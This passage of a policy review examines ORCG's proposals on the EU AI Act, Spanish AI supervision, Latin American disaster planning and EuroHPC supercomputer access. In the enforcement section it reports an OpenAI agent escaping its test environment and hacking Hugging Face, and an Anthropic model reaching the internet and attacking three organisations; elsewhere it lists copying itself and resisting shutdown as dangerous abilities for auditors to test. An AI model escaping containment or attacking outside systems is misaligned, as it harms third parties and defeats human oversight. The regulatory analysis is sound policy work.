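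The Act does provide for some independent advice through its Scientific Panel. The panel's vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Moës was lead author of the 2023 study Bas cited to support an independent office.

### Did ORCG influence the tiers?

In its 2024 retrospective, ORCG said it was pleased to have "contributed with information" to the formula that ties a provider's duties to criteria such as training compute. This modest claim is probably true, because ORCG published relevant proposals during the talks and had access to at least one member of the European Parliament.

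There is little reason to think its contribution was decisive. In July 2023, three months before Bas's position paper, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, proposed a category of "systemic foundation models" that regulators would identify partly by compute. Bas and colleagues cite this proposal. The Parliament's draft already required the AI Office to issue thresholds for "large training runs". By early November, the Spanish presidency had proposed a category of "high-impact foundation models" that could spread systemic risks. The Act's terms, "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk", are closer to these proposals than to Bas's "frontier models".

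Apart from ORCG's statement, there seems to be no public evidence that its information changed the text. ORCG was one of several groups making similar arguments, so even if a negotiator did rely on them, it would be hard to say whose they were. The position paper draws on one from the Future of Life Institute, and the journal article's acknowledgements include Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the institute's paper.

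### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bas had wanted rules on the last two, and Article 55 doesn't name either of them. The Commission is at least asking about them, but this doesn't create a legal duty to do either.

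Some of the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January. The Commission would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

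It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed both statements.

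Article 55 of the Act includes risks that stem from a model's development, which helps the Commission. But the article applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and a model still in testing may not be one. The Commission might have a stronger case if it argued that a company with models already on the market failed to manage the risks of its research, as people familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg.

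Bas wanted developers to have legal duties to test models and manage their risks during development, and wanted the EU to promote evaluations during training as good practice. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, and a developer that finds them early can stop training or delete the model before anyone leaks or steals it. The Code now calls for signatories to run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life, which can include points during training.

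Bas's wording would have given the Commission a clearer basis for examining what companies do before release. It might not have settled the present dispute, because the position paper did not propose changing the research exemption. The paper also did not discuss the risk of a model escaping during testing.

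## What did ORCG propose for Spain, Latin America and Europe's public supercomputers?

ORCG also made proposals for Spanish agencies, disaster-management systems in Latin America, and the supercomputers that European governments share. These institutions have much less control over the most capable models than the European Commission, which is in charge of the rules for those models. Bas co-authored all of these proposals.

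### Nine recommendations for Spain

The 2023 Spain report appeared under the organisation's name, but its authorship page lists six people. Bas is listed first, so he was probably the lead author, though nothing in the report shows who wrote which part.

Most of the work would fall to AESIA, Spain's agency for the supervision of artificial intelligence. The agency barely existed at the time. The government approved its statute on 22 August 2023, according to *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales also proposed tasks for SEDIA, the state secretariat for digitalisation and AI; INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute; and ENAC, which assesses the competence of inspection and certification firms.

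| Recommendation | Main content | Bodies named |
|---|---|---|
| Finding frontier systems | Screen the register of AI systems for those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | AESIA, SEDIA, Barcelona Supercomputing Center, AMETIC (an industry association) |
| Audits | Outside audits for frontier systems, stronger internal checks for others | AESIA, ENAC, OdiseIA (companies and universities), AI4People (a European forum) |
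| Red teaming | Networks of independent specialists who look for misuse and rehearse responses | AESIA, INCIBE, Joint Cyberspace Command, ministries |
| Risk management | Good practice on which risks to foresee and how far to reduce them | AESIA |
| Incident and risk databases | Shared lessons from accidents and foreseeable dangers | AESIA, INCIBE |
| Provider responsibility | Original providers stay liable when others change a system's purpose | AESIA |
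| Withdrawal plans | Market inspections and removal of harmful products | SEDIA |
| General-purpose systems and foundation models | Explicit coverage in the Act, with all the measures above for foundation models | None |
| Military AI | Guidelines for applying humanitarian law | None |

The register was part of the draft Act. Providers of systems above the compute threshold would have to register them at least three months before putting them on the EU market, to give authorities time to check them. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research institute, had suggested this period in an interview for the report. In the longer term, companies would report large projects before training began. Spain would also track the production and import of advanced chips to detect hidden projects.

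The adopted Act's two-week notification period instead starts when a model meets the threshold, regardless of when it is released. If a company then tests the model for six months, the Commission learns about it earlier than it would have under the Spanish proposal. But if the company wants to release the model immediately, the three-month rule would have given the authorities more time.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales proposed that private specialists audit the developer's internal governance, the model's capabilities and limits, and the effects and legality of its applications. They would do most of this before release and repeat it every year. The most urgent part was testing the model for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources, copying itself or resisting shutdown. To prevent leaks, auditors would run the model through an online interface or on the developer's hardware, and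 could not extract it.

The auditors would report to AESIA, and the developer would pay them. This saves public money but gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. Accreditation by ENAC would help only if its staff could tell a good model evaluation from a bad one. ENAC had accredited more than 50 organisations in information technology, but ORCG thought AI needed to be much more central to ENAC's work. ORCG expected Deloitte and PwC to do much of the auditing because of their size and experience. It also wanted more funding for non-profits, which it thought were freer to research new methods.

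The draft Act required providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but other developers would not necessarily learn anything from those reports. Under the proposal, authorities would anonymize the incidents, collect them in one database, look for patterns and publish a report every year, as the EU's cybersecurity agency already did in its own field. A parallel database would hold risks that evaluators had found before any harm occurred, since some AI accidents might do irreparable damage.

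Anonymity makes companies more willing to report, but it prevents customers from avoiding an unsafe product. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told ORCG that real incidents should be public and that companies should report near misses too. Confidentiality seems reasonable for near misses but is harder to justify after an accident has injured people.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales wanted SEDIA to write an inspection plan, modelled on Spain's plan for telecoms equipment, to make it practical to order a harmful system off the market. Inspectors would study the market, check how systems ran and whether their documents were in order, and temporarily take the riskiest ones off sale for laboratory tests. Providers would monitor their logs for serious incidents and reserve the right to cut off customers. These measures suit models that run on the provider's servers, but not models that people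 can download.

### What could the Spanish sandbox test?

The government selected 12 high-risk systems from 44 applications for its sandbox in April 2025. Eleven had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The participants received training on their duties, analysed and adapted their systems, and got help with compliance. The government also published technical guides that other companies can use until European standards are ready.

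In 2023, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a former member of Spain's AI advisory council, doubted that it was worth testing a regulation that did not exist yet, since the rules might change. By April 2025 the Act was in force, so most of this objection no longer applied. But six weeks after the sandbox closed, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties that participants had just prepared for.

The sandbox was the wrong kind of test for the rules on frontier models. Participants were included because of what their systems were used for, and the programme was aimed particularly at small companies and startups. The frontier rules apply to a handful of large developers because of what their models can do, and the Commission, not AESIA, supervises those developers. Toni Lorente of The Future Society, a think tank, had warned ORCG in 2023 that if the sandbox did not include general-purpose systems,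 its lessons would not necessarily apply to them.

ORCG knew that Spain had no training projects on the American or Chinese scale, and argued that authorities should practise monitoring on smaller cases and then extend it to frontier models. This is a good argument for procedures, because a small company can practise reporting an incident or getting the information it needs from the developer of the model inside its product. Small systems are much less useful for practising tests of whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown, because they probably can't do either. To practise those tests, a regulator would need a frontier developer to take part, and probably the AI Office as well.

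Future Spanish sandboxes may be even less suitable. At the closing event, AESIA announced it would open new ones under the government's AI bill, which ties each sandbox to the sector the responsible authority supervises. That is sensible for medical or financial AI, but a general-purpose model doesn't belong to a single sector.

### AESIA and the Spanish AI bill

The government approved the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to Congress, which assigned it to the economy committee on 8 June, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). It was still a bill at the end of August, and its progress since then is uncertain.

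AESIA, based in A Coruña, would be the central supervisor, according to La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2026). It would share the work with existing authorities. For example, the Bank of Spain would supervise AI in finance, and the data protection agency would handle data matters. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, describes AESIA as the single point of contact and general coordinator. AESIA is therefore close to the body ORCG had in mind for ordinary high-risk systems, but not for frontier models.

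The bill would also let authorities withdraw products, disconnect AI systems or ban them, which is the power ORCG wanted SEDIA to plan for. It would also create an inventory of risky AI systems in the central government (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). ORCG had wanted authorities to search a register for powerful private systems. An inventory of the state's own systems is closer to what ORCG recommended in Latin America.

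### AI as a disaster risk in Latin America

ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* covers Brazil and the region's Spanish-speaking countries. The report is undated, but it describes the AI Act as a law the EU would probably approve within months, so ORCG must have finished it around the end of 2023 or the start of 2024. The report has seven authors, and Bas was one of three lead authors who contributed equally.

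ORCG made three recommendations on AI:

- Every country should have both a national AI strategy or plan and a law, and should give one institution the main responsibility for AI. If a country becomes a place where companies train models, it should impose strict security and reliability standards on that training.
- Governments should monitor how AI spreads, starting with public services and critical infrastructure. If a health service uses AI to shorten its waiting lists, for instance, someone should keep checking that it doesn't discriminate against patients. Governments should also track the effects of automation on unemployment and inequality.
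- Latin American countries should take part in international talks on AI, so that they can influence the rules before others impose them. They have done this before with weapons. In 1967 they created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a densely populated region, and in 2023 they called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The more unusual proposal was to include AI in national disaster-risk systems, the networks of ministries, civil-protection agencies and local committees that prepare for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. ORCG looked at the five countries ranked highest for AI governance in a regional index: Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Colombia and Peru. None had included AI in its risk-management plans.

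According to ORCG, planners concentrate on dangers that are familiar, local and near in time. Costa Rica, for example, wrote an emergency plan for cyberattacks only after attackers hit thirty public institutions in 2022 and the government declared a state of emergency. ORCG wanted countries to assess such dangers beforehand. Each ministry would be responsible for the catastrophic risks in its field, the national risk agency would supervise the ministries, and an independent commission would audit the results. The institution in charge of AI would contribute its own risk assessments.

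A disaster agency in Peru can prepare hospitals and power companies for a long outage, even though it can't stop a laboratory in California from training a dangerous model. This preparation is useful whether an AI system, an ordinary criminal or a storm causes the outage. ORCG similarly advised countries to plan for the consequences that many hazards have in common.

The agencies already have a lot to do. Disasters affected 190 million people in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2000 and 2022, and in 2020 only 14 of the region's 33 countries had a national plan or strategy for reducing disaster risk. Adding AI to a list of risks takes little work, but an agency without a working flood plan has good reason to develop that first.

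In 2026 some countries were still working on basic AI laws. In Mexico, a leading deputy of the governing party proposed a constitutional amendment in August that would give Congress the power to legislate on AI, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). By late September Congress was moving towards a general AI law, but specialists warned that the country still had no national vision for the technology, according to ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA* (2026). Mexico may therefore pass the law that ORCG recommended before it adopts the strategy.

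Colombia's Congress was also considering AI regulation in August, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026). Ecuador's National Assembly shelved one bill with 88 votes, according to the Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador's *Pleno archiva Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*. Its education committee has taken up another. Even if the pending proposals pass, they won't automatically bring AI into disaster planning, because most countries in the region run their disaster systems under separate laws.

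### Can Europe's shared supercomputers train frontier models?

In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) considered how the EU should use the supercomputers of EuroHPC, a consortium of the European Commission, 35 countries and three private partners. In September 2024 EuroHPC had eight in operation and two larger ones on the way, including JUPITER in Germany. Its budget for 2021–2027 was about €7 billion, of which €2.1 billion would go to AI. The plan included a network of "AI Factories", which combine AI-oriented supercomputers with data centres, services and specialist staff.

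The Commission had promised to open these machines to startups that wanted to train models. Bas and Acelas thought this was unlikely to produce a frontier model, mainly because the largest technology companies had far more computing power. They compared peak speeds at the same numerical precision.

| Computing power in 2024 | AI chips | Speed relative to JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (under construction) | 24,000 GH200 | 1 |
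| xAI's Memphis cluster | 100,000 H100 | 4 |
| Microsoft and Oracle's planned cluster | 100,000 GB200 | 17 |
| Meta's expected total at the end of 2024 | Equivalent of 600,000 H100 | 25 |

Some of these figures came from press reports and preliminary data, and Meta's figure covers the whole company. The gaps are large enough that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

A single company would also get only part of a machine. EuroHPC's access scheme for AI offered up to 20% of the time on suitable supercomputers, shared among all the successful applicants. Suppose one company received that whole share of JUPITER for a year (31,536,000 seconds) and used the chips at 35% of their peak speed:

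2.38 × 10¹⁹ × 0.35 × 0.20 × 31,536,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about a ninth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok-3, so the calculation supports Bas and Acelas. But it is five times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A company could therefore use a shared European machine to train a model that falls under the Act's strictest rules, even if the model is well behind the frontier.

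Finally, Europe's leading AI companies had other sources of computing power. Mistral AI used Microsoft's computers, and Aleph Alpha had built a data centre with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Bas and Acelas expected such companies to avoid public machines because of the technical and administrative trouble. This is the weakest of their reasons, since a company that has some computing power may still want more, and European governments may not want such companies to depend on Microsoft.

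The EU has become more ambitious since then. In February 2025, the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and by October EuroHPC had selected 19 AI Factories. Each gigafactory would have about as many chips as xAI's Memphis cluster already had in 2024, though newer chips would be faster.

### Who should use the machines instead?

Bas and Acelas recommended giving the computing time to people the market neglects. They wanted EuroHPC to support applications in healthcare, cybersecurity, climate adaptation and public services, and to favour technologies that reduce risks over those that increase them. One existing example was Poro 34B, a language model trained on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI that outperformed all other open models in Finnish.

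Projects in biotechnology and cybersecurity can also help attackers. Bas and Acelas therefore wanted EuroHPC to check that large projects comply with the AI Act and do more good than harm. They also wanted it to consider keeping records of who runs the riskier projects and why. The Spain report had gone further, recommending that EuroHPC reject or suspend users of its largest allocations if they did not meet risk-management requirements.

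For small projects, Bas and Acelas wanted easier access. The smallest amount a researcher could request under the AI scheme was 7,000 node-hours, on the Slovenian supercomputer Vega. A node is a unit of the machine, and each of Vega's has four A100 chips:

7,000 × 4 = 28,000 chip-hours

Alpaca, a well-known model made by fine-tuning an existing one, needed eight A100 chips for three hours, or 24 chip-hours. The minimum request was almost 1,200 times as large. Bas and Acelas acknowledged that this comparison exaggerates the gap, because an academic project involves many more runs than the final one. They proposed a minimum of 200 node-hours (800 chip-hours), enough for about 33 Alpaca runs.

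Another rule limited *inference*, which means running a finished model, to 10% of each allocation. This is a serious obstacle for people who evaluate models or study how they work internally, since most of their work is running existing models. Bas and Acelas wanted to remove this limit as well. If the limit stayed, an evaluator with a 200 node-hour grant could spend only 20 node-hours running models.

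A lower minimum would bring in more applications to review. To handle them, Bas and Acelas suggested standardising the technical setup, recruiting more outside experts, and letting each AI Factory specialise in a research area, such as AI safety.

### A compute fund for the AI Office

Bas and Acelas also proposed giving the AI Office a budget of computing time to allocate at its discretion. The office could use some for its own projects but would pass most of it on to academics and independent evaluators. The budget would include credits for using commercial models online. Researchers could use these without knowing how to run a supercomputer, and could test models that developers refused to put on EuroHPC's machines.

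There was some evidence that this kind of support works. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends researchers a cluster of chips, which by then had contributed to more than a hundred academic papers. Bas and Acelas suggested that the fund could also cover costs other than computing and provide expert technical help.

The fund could strengthen the EU's rules on outside testing. If the AI Office helped more evaluators gain experience, fewer companies could skip an outside evaluation under the Code of Practice on the grounds that nobody qualified was available.

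But credits buy only the access that a company already sells, so evaluators can't use them to test a model before release or examine its internal workings. For deeper access, Bas and Acelas suggested a secure cluster where researchers could fine-tune models and study their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. To protect the weights from capable thieves, the EU would probably need a physically isolated building, special hardware protection and an experienced security team. This would cost much more than credits.

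The last recommendation was to treat all this as a pilot for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that more than 20 countries run together. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised a research council along those lines in July 2024. Cost estimates for such a project ranged from €35 billion to €120 billion over three to seven years. EuroHPC's €2.1 billion for AI is 2% to 6% of that. This is enough to try out ways of sharing computers and supporting evaluators, but far too little to test whether European countries could build frontier models together.
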